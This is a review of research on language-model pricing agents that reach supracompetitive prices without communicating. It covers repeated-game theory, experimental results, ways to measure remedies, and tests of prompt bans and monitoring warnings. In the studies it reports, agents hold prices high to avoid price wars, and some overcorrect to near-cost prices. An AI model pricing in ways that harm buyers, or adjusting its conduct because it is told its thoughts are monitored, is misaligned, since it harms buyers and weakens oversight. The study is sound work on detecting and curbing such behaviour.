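# Keeping language-model pricing agents competitive: instructions, training, market rules and audits

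## Why language-model sellers price too high, and where a remedy can act

A pricing agent is a language model that sets a seller's price. It reads a written instruction (the prompt), a record of past prices and sales, and its own earlier notes, then outputs a price. Firms have begun to use such tools. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the adopters. When competing sellers all use pricing agents, prices can settle above the competitive level, even though nobody told the agents to collude and the agents never communicated with each other. Economists call such prices supracompetitive. The proposed remedies range from an extra sentence in the prompt to fines and audits. To work, each must change something that keeps prices high.

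Collusion can be explicit or tacit. In explicit collusion, sellers agree to keep prices high. In tacit collusion, they neither agree nor communicate, and each keeps its price high because it expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, note that tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense, and is called collusion because its outcome can resemble a cartel's. Daniel Glad, head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a meeting of the minds, and that courts had dismissed two suits over hotel-pricing software mainly because the plaintiffs had not pleaded an agreement among the competitors. He also warned firms that "The model did it"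 is not compliance. Still, a prosecutor has little basis for a case if two shops' agents have separately stopped undercutting each other, which is a good reason to look for remedies that do not depend on finding an agreement.

Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" more loosely, for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms reach without people designing them to. An agent that overprices because it sets prices badly fits their definition, but it is not colluding tacitly. A remedy that works by weakening retaliation would not correct its prices.

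### The pricing game

Much of the experimental work uses one small market, which Emilio Calvano and three co-authors had used in 2020 to study an older kind of trial-and-error pricing algorithm. It is a repeated Bertrand game: sellers choose prices, buyers respond, and the same sellers meet again next period knowing what happened before. With two sellers charging p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

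units. This is the logit demand formula. The quality of each product is a = 2, the appeal of buying nothing is a₀ = 0, and μ = 0.25 measures how different the two products seem to buyers (the smaller μ is, the more readily they move to the cheaper one). The factor 100 sets the scale, so that q₁ reads as the number of buyers, out of 100 possible ones, who choose seller 1. Each unit costs its seller 1.

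A seller that takes its rival's price as given maximizes its profit when its mark-up over cost is μ/(1 − s), where s is its share of possible buyers. If both sellers do this, each serves 47.1 percent of buyers and charges 1.473, a mark-up of 0.25/(1 − 0.471) = 0.473. This is the Bertrand–Nash price, the competitive benchmark, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both products would replace s with their combined share, because it gains nothing when a buyer switches from one to the other. That gives the monopoly price of 1.925.

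At the monopoly price there is money to be made by cheating. The best reply to a rival who charges 1.925 is 1.662.

| Situation | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's sales | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.473 | 1.473 | 47.1 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| Both hold the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 36.5 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| Seller 1 undercuts | 1.662 | 1.925 | 62.2 | 41.17 | 20.08 |

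### What the agents did

Fish and colleagues published their experiment in January 2024 and have extended it, most recently in August 2026. GPT-4 set both sellers' prices in the main runs. They chose it because it was the only one of the five models they tried that found the best price for a seller with no rival. Claude 2.1 refused the task in two of its three runs. Each run lasts 300 periods. In every period, each agent receives the unit cost, a text that discourages prices above a ceiling, and up to 100 periods of history showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It also receives the plans and insights it wrote in the previous period. It does not receive the demand formula or any hint that its rival is a computer, and it can communicate with the other agent only through the prices it sets.

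Every prompt begins by telling the agent that its top priority is to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long ...", then ends in one of two ways. P1 tells the agent to explore many pricing strategies but says it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 also tells the agent to explore, "including possibly risky or aggressive options", and reminds it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Under P2, the agent should settle on a strategy only once it is confident that no other earns more.

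The researchers ran each prompt 21 times, seven times at each of three currency scales, in case a model treats 1.90 and 19.00 differently. Over the last 50 periods, both prompts produced prices above the competitive benchmark. P2 prices averaged 1.689, with a profit of 28.6 per seller. P1 prices were clearly higher and in some runs exceeded the monopoly price, with profits close to the monopoly level. Neither prompt's ending mentions retaliation or restraint. P2 also did not lower prices by giving the agent new information, since P1 agents said yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether a price below the competitor's would sell more. When a P1 seller faced a P2 seller in further runs, both priced above the benchmark, and the P2 seller charged less and earned more.

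The pattern persists in models newer than GPT-4, but its strength varies, so a firm cannot infer its own agent's behaviour from results for another model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with P1 and measured a mean price of 1.79 and a median of 1.72, while mean profit (27.19) fell below the median (29.19). A few runs probably overshot the monopoly price and earned less as a result. In a small pilot for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), GPT-6-Luna agents with the P1 prompt played five such markets. Three settled into a band around the monopoly price and the other two stayed above it, which looks more like clumsy overpricing. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a much weaker effect. There, 76 percent of P1 runs ended above the competitive benchmark, but only 29 percent of P2 runs did, and the P2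 average was below it.

### Fear of price wars

The agents' written plans suggest that they held back to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mention a price war. By a measure of similarity in meaning, 221 of these were about avoiding one. P1 agents, which set higher prices, wrote about 60 percent of the 221. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found the same behavior in agents that had full price histories. These agents sometimes rejected an undercut that would have been profitable immediately, reasoning that the rival would then lower its future prices.

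What a model writes may not drive its choice, and 239 sentences out of 88,419 is a small share. To test whether such text affects prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the 42 runs to points between periods 2 and 13, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, wiped its insights, and let it price again. Across 3,024 such trials the price rose by a modest 0.039 on average, about 4 percent of the monopoly mark-up. The rise was 0.058 in P2 runs and only 0.020 in P1 runs, as one would expect if P1 agents already leaned towards avoiding price wars. The same procedure with sentences in favour of undercutting lowered prices by 0.038, so the content of the sentence matters, and wiping the insights can't be the whole explanation.

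They also looked for punishment, meaning price cuts in response to a rival's earlier cut. In P1 runs, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's own price was about one cent lower in the next period (a coefficient of 0.103), and the response faded gradually. In P2 runs the coefficient was 0.022. The signs fit a scheme of reward and punishment, but the responses are puzzlingly small. Suppose a P1 agent priced at 1.925 and its rival cut to 1.662 and stayed there. These coefficients imply that the agent would eventually lower its price by about five cents, and the rival would still earn around 39 a period, well above the 33.75 from holding the high price. The coefficients average over small, routine price changes, so they may understate the response to a large cut. Taken at face value, though, the retaliation is too weak to deter a seller that knew about it, and the agents hold back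 to avoid a price war even though their rivals would barely respond to a cut.

### When tacit collusion can hold

Economists have a standard account of how much fear would be justified. Write C for a seller's profit per period while both hold the monopoly price (33.75), D for the profit from a one-period undercut (41.17) and N for the competitive profit (22.29). Suppose that both sellers hold the high price until somebody cuts, and that after any cut both charge the competitive price for good. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Holding the price forever is worth C + δC + δ²C + …, which sums to C/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth D now and N in every period after that, or D + δN/(1 − δ). Holding is at least as good when

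C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, which rearranges to δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N) = 7.42/18.88 ≈ 0.39.

An undercut brings in 7.42 once and costs 11.46 in every later period. For undercutting to pay, a seller would have to discount the future at about 154 percent per period, and no firm that reprices weekly or daily discounts it nearly that steeply. The threat of retaliation is also credible, because once both sellers charge the competitive price, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. Ivaldi and colleagues require both that retaliation hurt enough and that carrying it out be in the punisher's own interest.

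The threshold depends on the market. For identical products, where the slightest undercut wins every buyer, Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of 1/2 for two sellers and 1 − 1/n for n sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fraction but lets a cheating seller cut only to the competitive price. In the market above, that less profitable cut earns 36.79, and the threshold drops to 0.21.

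This analysis of incentives shows that high prices can last among sellers who calculate, but not whether they will. Competitive pricing in every period is just as stable, at any discount factor δ, and Bichler and colleagues stress that repeated-game theory cannot predict which of the possible outcomes a given set of learning sellers will reach. Language models need not reason this way at all. Keppo and colleagues offer their model as a way to predict the direction of effects, not as a description of how the agents think. They told pairs of DeepSeek agents what discount factor to use. As the model predicts, pairs told to use 0.95 settled at a higher price, 1.80 on average, than pairs told to use zero, which settled at the competitive price of 1.47.

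Fish and colleagues saw no such response when they rewrote P2 to say that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". Prices averaged 1.685 with the new prompt, against 1.689 with the original. A seller with a δ of 0.9 also prefers early profit, and 0.9 is far above 0.39, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The rewritten prompt also made the agents' plans 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, which is harder to reconcile with any model of discounting.

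### Where a remedy can act

Garra sorts remedies by whether they change the agents' instructions, their payoffs or who takes part in the market. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, start from the tools authorities use against human cartels: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance. We can sort remedies somewhat more finely by which quantity in the condition for tacit collusion they affect.

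| What the remedy changes | How it bears on the condition | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Leaves C, D and N alone; alters what the agent aims at or expects of its rival | The firm |
| The agent's weights or internal activations | The same, without relying on the prompt | The model's developer, or a firm that runs its own model |
| What the agent observes | Lowers the chance that a rival notices and answers a cut | The firm, a platform, a data supplier |
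| The agent's payoff | Lowers C through fines, or blocks the high price outright | An agency or a platform |
| The agent's competitors | Divides C among more sellers, or adds one that does not play along | An agency or a platform |
| The timing of prices, and which seller buyers see first | Lengthens the time an undercut earns D, or raises D | A platform or a legislator |
| The chance of being checked | Makes a penalty on C more likely | An agency or an outside auditor |

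Collusion between patient sellers is hard to prevent. Keppo and colleagues gave their patient agents a discount factor of δ = 0.95. If a rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, their formula implies that collusion holds when δ is above (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)). Halving ρ raises this threshold from 0.39 to 0.56, but ρ has to fall to about 3 percent before collusion fails at δ = 0.95. Hiding prices may not lower ρ that far, because in a market without noise a seller that is undercut sees its own sales drop from 36.5 to 21.7. Other remedies also have to be large to make collusion fail. A rule would have to delay a rival's response by 19 periods, or the expected fine for holding the monopoly price would have to reach about 10.5 per period, more than nine-tenths of the profit that collusion adds. With identical products, the market would need 21 sellers.

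Prices set by language-model agents have fallen toward the competitive level much sooner than the condition predicts. In the experiments of Keppo and colleagues, prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two patient agents, 7 percent above when one of the two could not see its rival's past prices, and 3 percent above with five sellers. The condition is therefore a fair guide to the direction of a remedy's effect, but a poor one to how much of the remedy a market needs. A mild measure that works because today's agents are poor strategists may also stop working on better ones.

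Some tools used against human cartels are hard to apply to pricing agents. Leniency rewards the first conspirator to confess, but agents that never made an agreement have nothing to confess, as Idowu and colleagues acknowledge. They describe one way round this, Banerjee's rule, which guarantees revenue to the first seller to cut its price if the others then punish it. The guarantee replaces N with something better for that seller. Sanctions are also hard to target. A firm can replace a penalised agent with a slightly altered copy at almost no cost, so a fine or ban has to apply to the seller to have a lasting effect.

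Remedies that act only on the agent, through its instructions or its weights, do not change the firm's incentives. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares a written ban with a rule whose breach has consequences. In its market, where sellers chose quantities instead of prices, only the enforced rule reliably reduced collusion. Judging by profits in the pricing game, a firm gains from a written ban if its agent undercuts a rival that keeps charging 1.925. But if the rival's agent follows it down to the competitive price, both firms lose a third of their profit, and each has a reason to remove the ban from its agent's instructions.

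## How to tell whether a remedy has worked

Suppose a firm adds a ban on collusion to its agent's prompt, and the average price drops from 1.70 to 1.50. The ban may have worked as intended, but the drop could also come from chance, or from an agent that prices badly and makes different mistakes under the new prompt. A fair test has to separate these explanations. The most common measure in this literature sometimes scores a bad outcome as a good one, so the test also needs a measure that avoids this error.

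### Running the test

The test starts by giving the agent a market to itself. A seller without a rival cannot collude, so if it misses the most profitable (monopoly) price, it is pricing badly. Fish and colleagues ran each candidate model three times for 300 periods. A model passed if the 10th and 90th percentiles of its prices over the last 100 periods were both within 5 percent of the monopoly price. The check tests the whole agent, including the notes it keeps between periods. When the researchers erased GPT-4's plans and insights between periods, only 6 of 12 runs found the monopoly price, compared with 12 of 12 when the notes were kept.

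If an agent prices poorly without a rival, its behavior against one is hard to interpret. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. With no rival, this agent earned about 72 percent of the highest possible profit when told to maximize profit, but averaged 88 percent when told to maximize demand. If such an agent set high prices in a two-seller market, the cause could be tacit collusion or poor pricing.

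Keppo and colleagues also tested whether agents set the competitive price when told to care only about the current period's profit. Their DeepSeek agents did, but their GPT-5-mini agents settled below it, at 1.05, barely above cost. Without this check, a tester might credit a remedy with very low prices that the model produces anyway when it has no reason to think ahead.

Next, the tester runs a baseline with the same model, prompts and market but without the remedy. The tester then adds the remedy under at least two prompt wordings, because wording alone can change prices as much as a remedy does. A remedy that lowers prices under prompt P1 to the competitive benchmark may push prices under P2, which start lower, well below it.

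The comparison should use the final periods, after the agents have stopped exploring. Fish and colleagues average prices over periods 251 to 300, as does Garra. Riemer and colleagues average all 300 periods and start their agents near the competitive price, so if prices rose slowly, the average would understate how high they ended up. Keppo and colleagues stop a run once all prices have stayed within 5 percent of the lowest one for 100 consecutive periods. For runs that never meet this condition, they report the lowest price in period 1,000, which makes any remedy that keeps prices unsettled look better than it is.

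Language models settle quickly, and Garra's mostly did so by about period 150. Older pricing algorithms may take longer. Bichler and colleagues found that markets of trial-and-error learners took a median of 600,000 periods to reach competitive prices. A 300-period test that pairs a language model with such an algorithm would measure the algorithm while it is still learning.

Each run should count as one observation, because prices in consecutive periods tend to be close. In Garra's P1 runs, a price one cent higher in one period went with a price about 0.9 cents higher in the next, so the final fifty periods contain little more information than a few. Fish and colleagues take one seller's average from each run and compare the two groups of runs with Welch's t-test, which does not assume the groups have equal variance.

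### Price index, profit index and buyer surplus

Two indices place an outcome between competition and monopoly. For the market in these experiments, with p the average price and π the average profit per seller, they are

price index = (p − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

profit index = (π − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29).

The price index and the profit index both equal 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Garra uses Δ for the price index, while Riemer and colleagues use it for the profit index. Bichler and colleagues use a different price index, which is 0 when price equals cost and 1 when price reaches the ceiling. Competitive prices in their market score about 0.13, so that score does not indicate a problem.

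Neither index measures what buyers lose. Buyer surplus does: it is the value that buyers get from the products beyond what they pay. With logit demand and both sellers charging p, it equals

25 × ln(2e^((2 − p)/0.25) + 1),

where 25 is the 100 possible buyers times μ. If prices are so high that nobody buys, the surplus is zero. If both prices rise by a cent, it falls by about a cent for every unit sold. When the sellers charge different prices, one exponential term for each seller replaces the doubled term.

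The table below applies these formulas to six prices. None of its rows is an experimental result.

| Price charged by both sellers | Price index | Profit per seller | Profit index | Buyer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | −0.96 | 1.98 | −1.77 | 113.6 |
| 1.473 (competitive) | 0 | 22.29 | 0 | 71.5 |
| 1.70 | 0.50 | 30.42 | 0.71 | 50.8 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 1 | 33.75 | 1 | 32.7 |
| 2.35 | 1.94 | 22.29 | 0.00 | 10.0 |
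| 2.40 | 2.05 | 20.14 | −0.19 | 8.5 |

At a price of 1.70, each seller sells 43.46 units and earns 0.70 × 43.46 = 30.42. The price is halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price, with an index of 0.227/0.452 = 0.50, but the profit index is already 8.13/11.46 = 0.71. Profit changes little near its peak, so the first half of the price rise brings most of the extra profit. Buyers have lost 53 percent of what they would lose under monopoly, a share much closer to the price index than to the profit index. A remedy that lowers the price from 1.925 to 1.70 therefore undoes nearly half of the harm to buyers, while the profit index falls by only 0.29.

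The profit index is misleading when prices exceed the monopoly price. Sellers then lose more from departing customers than they gain in margin, so the index falls while buyers pay more. At a price of 2.35, buyers keep only a seventh of the surplus they would have under competition, but the index is back to zero, its value under perfectly competitive behavior, and at 2.40 it is negative.

Agents can set prices so high that their profit index is low. When Riemer and colleagues replaced the words "price" and "profit" in the prompt with symbols and described how the symbols were related, prices averaged about 2.4 and the profit index was about −0.2. When an instruction not to collude raised prices and cut profits, they called the fall in the index a "red herring". In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, untreated GPT-5-mini agents that were told to be patient charged 2.31 on average. If both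 sellers held that price, their profit index would be only 0.14, and an auditor who looked at profit alone would probably let them pass.

The profit index is still worth reporting next to the price, because a gap between the two can reveal erratic pricing. In the GPT-5.2 runs of Fish and colleagues, the mean price gives a price index of 0.70, but the mean profit gives a profit index of only 0.43. Two sellers who steadily charged that mean price would have a profit index of 0.89. The profit index also depends on whether profit is counted before or after fines. If sellers keep charging 1.925 and each pay a fine of 10.5 per period, their profit index after fines is 0.08, even though buyers have gained nothing.

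### Prices that fall too far

A remedy overcorrects when it pushes prices below the competitive benchmark. For example, an instruction to avoid collusion lowered the prices set by patient GPT-5-mini agents from 2.31 to 1.04.

Compared with competition, a price of 1.04 gives buyers 42 more in surplus and costs the two sellers 41 in profit, so the market as a whole loses nothing in this model. A price that low may still do harm, because the model leaves out fixed costs such as rent and salaries, and a seller whose profit has fallen by 91 percent may be unable to pay them. If that seller leaves the market, buyers face a monopolist. Competition doesn't hold the price at 1.04. A seller whose rival charges that much could nearly quadruple its own profit by charging 1.33, so an agent that stays at 1.04 has stopped pursuing profit.

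Garra warns that prices below the benchmark may reflect excessive pressure rather than a return to competition. Riemer and colleagues would require a certified agent to price rationally near the benchmark, not merely to avoid excess profit. Both positions imply that prices can be too low as well as too high, so a test should report how far they lie above or below the benchmark in each run. An average index of zero can also result when agents overcharge in half the runs and sell close to cost in the other half.

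### Benchmarks that move

Some remedies change the market and therefore its competitive price. Garra recomputed both benchmarks after adding a third seller. Keppo and colleagues instead compared markets of three, four and five sellers with the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. Their figure of 3 percent for five-seller markets is the gap between the final price of 1.51 and that two-seller price.

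With five sellers, however, each has a smaller share of buyers, so the formula for the competitive mark-up gives a price of 1.31. The monopoly price rises to 2.10, because a single owner of five products has more sales to protect. Against these benchmarks, prices were 15 percent above the competitive level and the price index was 0.26, not 0.09. The index is still far below the 0.73 of the two-seller markets, so extra sellers did help, though by less than the published percentage suggests. Prices were probably even further above the competitive level, because these runs never settled and 1.51 is therefore an average of lowest prices.

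### Too few runs and too little to remedy

Running these agents takes time and money, so samples are small. Fish and colleagues used 21 runs per prompt, and Riemer and colleagues used 20 per condition. Keppo and colleagues used ten, and only five with GPT-5-mini. The GPT-4o baseline in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), a study of fine-tuning, comes from three runs of 300 rounds.

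The number of runs needed depends on how much their results vary. Ten runs were plenty for two patient DeepSeek agents, because the price had a standard deviation of just 0.027 across them, but Garra's runs varied far more.

Garra's study compares three remedies and shows several of these problems at once. GPT-4 was too expensive, so Garra looked for a cheaper substitute. DeepSeek-V3 failed the monopoly check and DeepSeek-V3.1 passed, and the whole set of experiments then cost about $100. The untreated baseline copies the design of Fish and colleagues, including the three currency scales. To save money, Garra tested the remedies at one scale only, with seven runs per prompt, and compared them with the seven untreated runs at that scale:

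| Untreated DeepSeek-V3.1, seven runs per prompt | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | 1.730 | 1.398 |
| Price index | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Runs above the competitive benchmark | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

The average price in the P2 column is already below the benchmark, so there is almost nothing to remedy, and a good remedy would leave that price unchanged or even raise it. Evidence that a remedy curbs overpricing has to come from P1, where the average excess over the competitive price is 0.26.

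Seven runs are barely enough to detect a change of that size. Garra reports a p-value of 0.0105 for the 0.33 price gap between the two prompts, which implies a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 0.23 in either direction. If treated runs vary about as much as untreated ones, a remedy that removed the entire excess would barely be detectable, and one that removed half of it would usually go undetected. Halving the margin would take about 28 runs per condition.

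The P1 baseline may also be high by chance. All seven untreated P1 runs at the chosen scale ended above the benchmark, but only nine of the 14 at the other two scales did. Garra found no significant difference between the scales, but with seven runs at each, the test could miss a large difference. If the seven baseline runs were unusually high, seven new runs would probably come out lower even if the remedy had no effect.

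Garra's significance tests compare P1 prices with P2 prices after a remedy is applied, rather than treated P1 prices with untreated ones. If the difference between prompts stops being significant, the remedy may have closed the gap, or seven runs may have been too few to detect it. Garra's average prices are therefore more informative than its p-values, though they are only rough estimates.

### Carrying a result over to another agent

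Repeating an experiment on one model does not show that the result holds for another. An instruction not to collude raised prices in the small DeepSeek model that Riemer and colleagues tested, but the same instruction brought GPT-5.4's price to 1.474, almost exactly the competitive price. GPT-5.4 also started closer to the competitive price, at 1.554 without the instruction.

The same kind of model can behave differently depending on how a firm sets it up. Bichler and colleagues tested agents in a market where the cheaper seller wins every buyer. Agents that read the full record of past prices and set one price every period could keep prices high. Other agents read only a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, chose the probabilities the software used to draw prices. When these agents competed against others of the same type, prices moved toward the competitive level. The two setups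 also used different prompts, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause. Still, a firm that changes its agent's memory, data feed or repricing schedule should run the test again.

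## Instructing the agent not to collude

A compliance instruction is a passage in a pricing agent's prompt that forbids collusion or warns the agent about monitoring or penalties. It is very easy to add, since a firm can write one sentence without changing the model or the market. But similar instructions have had conflicting results in tests, bringing prices to the competitive level, lowering them almost to cost, barely changing them, or raising them.

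### What the instructions say

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues tried four kinds of instruction in the same market. The first is a plain ban, which tells the agent that it is "imperative that you avoid both intentional and tacit collusion with competitors". The second adds a description of cartels from Wikipedia. The third supplements the ban with a warning that fines "could be catastrophic for the long-term stability of the user's business". The fourth kind, monitoring warnings, contains no ban but tells the agent that the government is watching its behavior, its thoughts or both to make sure it is not colluding.

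The cartel text is an odd thing to give a pricing agent, because the agent could read it as a list of things to avoid or as instructions for colluding. It lists what a cartel must do to succeed, such as checking on its members and punishing those who cheat. It also explains that high prices last only if sellers take a long view and can detect price cuts and punish them hard enough.

Garra used a two-sentence warning that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and that sustained supracompetitive pricing "may trigger intervention or penalties". Keppo and colleagues told agents to avoid collusion but did not specify how. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote the longest text, a "constitution" that prohibits coordinating output with competitors, dividing up the market and restricting output to inflate prices. They added that the firms' decisions may be monitored.

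All these texts appeared alongside an instruction to maximize profit. No regulator watched these markets or penalized collusion, so any effect the warnings had came from the words alone.

### What happened to prices

The table shows average prices in the two-seller pricing game, where the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Each average comes from 20 runs for Riemer and colleagues, seven for Garra, and five for Keppo and colleagues.

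| Study | Agent | Instruction | Price without it | Price with it | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemer and colleagues | Small DeepSeek model | Ban | 1.669 | 1.900 | 0.43 to 0.94 |
| | | Ban and cartel description | 1.669 | 2.068 | 0.43 to 1.32 |
| | | Ban and threat of fines | 1.669 | 1.957 | 0.43 to 1.07 |
| | | Behavior monitored | 1.669 | 1.619 | 0.43 to 0.32 |
| | | Thoughts monitored | 1.669 | 1.716 | 0.43 to 0.54 |
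| | | Both monitored | 1.669 | 1.566 | 0.43 to 0.21 |
| | GPT-5.4 | Ban, in all three versions | 1.554 | 1.474 | 0.18 to 0.00 |
| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1, prompt P1 | Monitoring and penalties | 1.730 | 1.582 | 0.57 to 0.24 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.1, prompt P2 | Monitoring and penalties | 1.398 | 1.453 | −0.17 to −0.04 |
| Keppo and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, two patient agents | Ban | 2.312 | 1.044 | 1.86 to −0.95 |

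Agents running on the small DeepSeek model charged more when told to avoid collusion. Their average price was 1.900, higher even than the 1.782 they charged when Riemer and colleagues told them outright to collude. With the ban, each seller's sales fell from 43.5 units to 34.8 and the profit index fell from 0.442 to 0.188, so sellers and buyers both did worse. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the price rise of 0.23 has a margin of error of about 0.20, so the ban probably did raise prices, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Average prices were higher still with the cartel description and with the threat of fines, though neither differs from the plain ban by more than chance could explain.

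Warnings of monitoring did less harm but helped little. Only the warning about both behavior and thoughts seems to have had an effect beyond noise, and even that depends on which margin of error one uses for the untreated price, because the paper prints 0.070 in one table and 0.116 in another. Agents explicitly ordered to collude charged between 1.747 and 1.768 when warned, only slightly less than without a warning. A milder prompt only recommended cooperating with the competitor. When the researchers told agents with that prompt that the government was monitoring their thoughts, the profit index nearly doubled, from 0.323 to 0.621. The researchers made nine such comparisons, so one odd result is not very surprising.

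Under all three versions of the ban, GPT-5.4 charged an average price of 1.474, a tenth of a cent above the competitive price, and the runs differed much less from one another than they had without the instruction. No other compliance instruction in these tests worked as well, but the set-up may exaggerate the ban's effect. The agents started near the competitive price, and GPT-5.4's prices rose only to 1.554 without the ban. An agent that took the ban as a reason to leave prices alone would therefore also have ended near 1.474. Runs that start at the monopoly price would show whether the ban makes agents price competitively or just leave prices where they are, which a firm whose prices are already high needs to know.

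Garra's warning removed more than half of the overcharge under P1, the prompt that tells the agent not to undermine profitability, but six of the seven runs stayed above the benchmark. With so few runs, the fall of 0.15 could be due to chance. Under P2, which reminds the agent that lower prices sell more, the price rose slightly, and four runs ended above the benchmark instead of two. The P2 price had been too low, so the rise was an improvement, but a warning against high prices is unlikely to have caused it.

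The warning also does not seem to have changed how the agents treated each other. Their plans appear to have mentioned price wars at similar rates, in 38 sentences per run for untreated agents and 36 for warned agents. Garra infers that the warning made price wars less prominent in the agents' reasoning, based on totals of 1,610 and 503 sentences, but the first total appears to cover all 42 untreated runs and the second covers only 14. The warned agents also kept following each other's prices. Under P1, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, an agent's own price in the next period was about two cents lower, with or without the warning. Some warned agents wrote about antitrust compliance in their plans, but P1 agents still tended to write about keeping to a stable, profitable price.

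In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, the ban on collusion had an effect far too large to be chance. With two patient GPT-5-mini agents, prices fell from 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it. When a patient agent was paired with one that cared only about the current period, prices fell from 1.999 to 1.052. The one exception to these near-cost prices came when one of two patient agents could not see its rival's past prices. There, the ban lowered the average price from 2.087 to 1.444, just 2 percent below the competitive level. It is unclear why hiding data from one seller should prevent the overcorrection.

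Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested their constitution in a different game, where two firms choose how much of each of two products to make and the market then sets the prices. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. Collusion here means dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialization and concentration exceeded their competitive levels.

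Across 90 runs per condition, the constitution lowered the average grade from 3.10 to 3.02 and the share of severe cases from 50 percent to 44 percent. Given the spread between runs, the true improvement is unlikely to exceed 0.4 of a grade. The effect varied among the six combinations of models. Markets with two Grok-4 Fast agents improved from 3.20 to 2.40, markets with two GPT-5 Mini agents worsened from 2.93 to 3.60, and the other four changed by 0.2 or less.

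### Why the results conflict

Model ability explains part of the conflict. The small DeepSeek model, which already priced poorly without a rival, raised its prices under the same bans that lowered GPT-5.4's. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the extra text in the prompt worsened the weaker model's decisions ("context rot"), and the GPT-5.4 results fit that explanation.

Ability cannot explain GPT-5-mini's results, though. In one study a ban brought its prices down to near cost, while in the other a longer and more detailed ban did not stop it from dividing the market. The worsening from 2.93 to 3.60 may be chance, since each figure comes from 15 runs, but there was nothing like the price collapse in the pricing game. Either the wording of the ban or the game must explain the difference.

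The constitution of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues prohibits specializing in particular products, but it also requires each firm to choose the quantities that maximize its own profit. These rules are hard to reconcile because some specialization is competitive. In the study that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, demand has an intercept of 100 and unit costs are 40 and 50. A competing firm's output of a product is then proportional to 100, minus twice its own cost, plus its rival's cost. This is 70 for the product it makes at lower cost and 40 for the other, so the firm makes 1.75 times as much of the first as of the second. An agent that doesn't know the demand formula can't tell when specialization exceeds the competitive level.

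The grades record which firm makes what and don't directly measure the price buyers pay, so an instruction could lower prices without changing the grade. Total profit was 4 percent lower with the constitution, a difference that is also within the range of chance.

All these instructions specify what the agent should avoid but leave it to work out what to do instead. Agents in the pricing game never see the demand formula, so they cannot calculate the competitive price. When warned against "supra-competitive" pricing, they therefore cannot tell which prices are too high. A cautious agent can be sure of complying only by charging very little, which is roughly what GPT-5-mini did.

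Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini agents told to consider only the current period priced just as low without any ban. The ban may have made the patient agents stop planning ahead, leaving them to rely on the model's own notion of competition. Perhaps that notion comes from the textbook case of identical products, where competition drives the price down to cost. This is a guess, but it would explain why two different prompts led to the same wrong price.

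### Telling the agent to compete

A firm could instead tell the agent how to price competitively. In the pricing game, a seller competes if it takes its rival's latest price as given and picks the price that earns it the most this period. Two sellers that began at the monopoly price of 1.925 and followed this rule exactly would charge 1.662, 1.555, 1.508 and 1.488 over the next four periods. The last of these is within about 1 percent of the competitive price.

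In the closest test of this rule so far, Keppo and colleagues instructed agents to ignore future profit. The instruction worked for their DeepSeek agents but not for their GPT-5-mini agents, so its effectiveness depends on how well the model can find a profitable price. A firm can check this beforehand.

P2 is a looser version of the same idea, since it encourages undercutting without mentioning collusion or the law. For Garra's agents, replacing P1 with P2 lowered the average price by 0.33, while adding the regulator's warning to P1 lowered it by only 0.15. Of the four combinations, P2 with the warning came closest to the benchmark, at 1.453. With GPT-4, however, P2 still left prices well above the benchmark, so the prompt does not guarantee competitive prices either.

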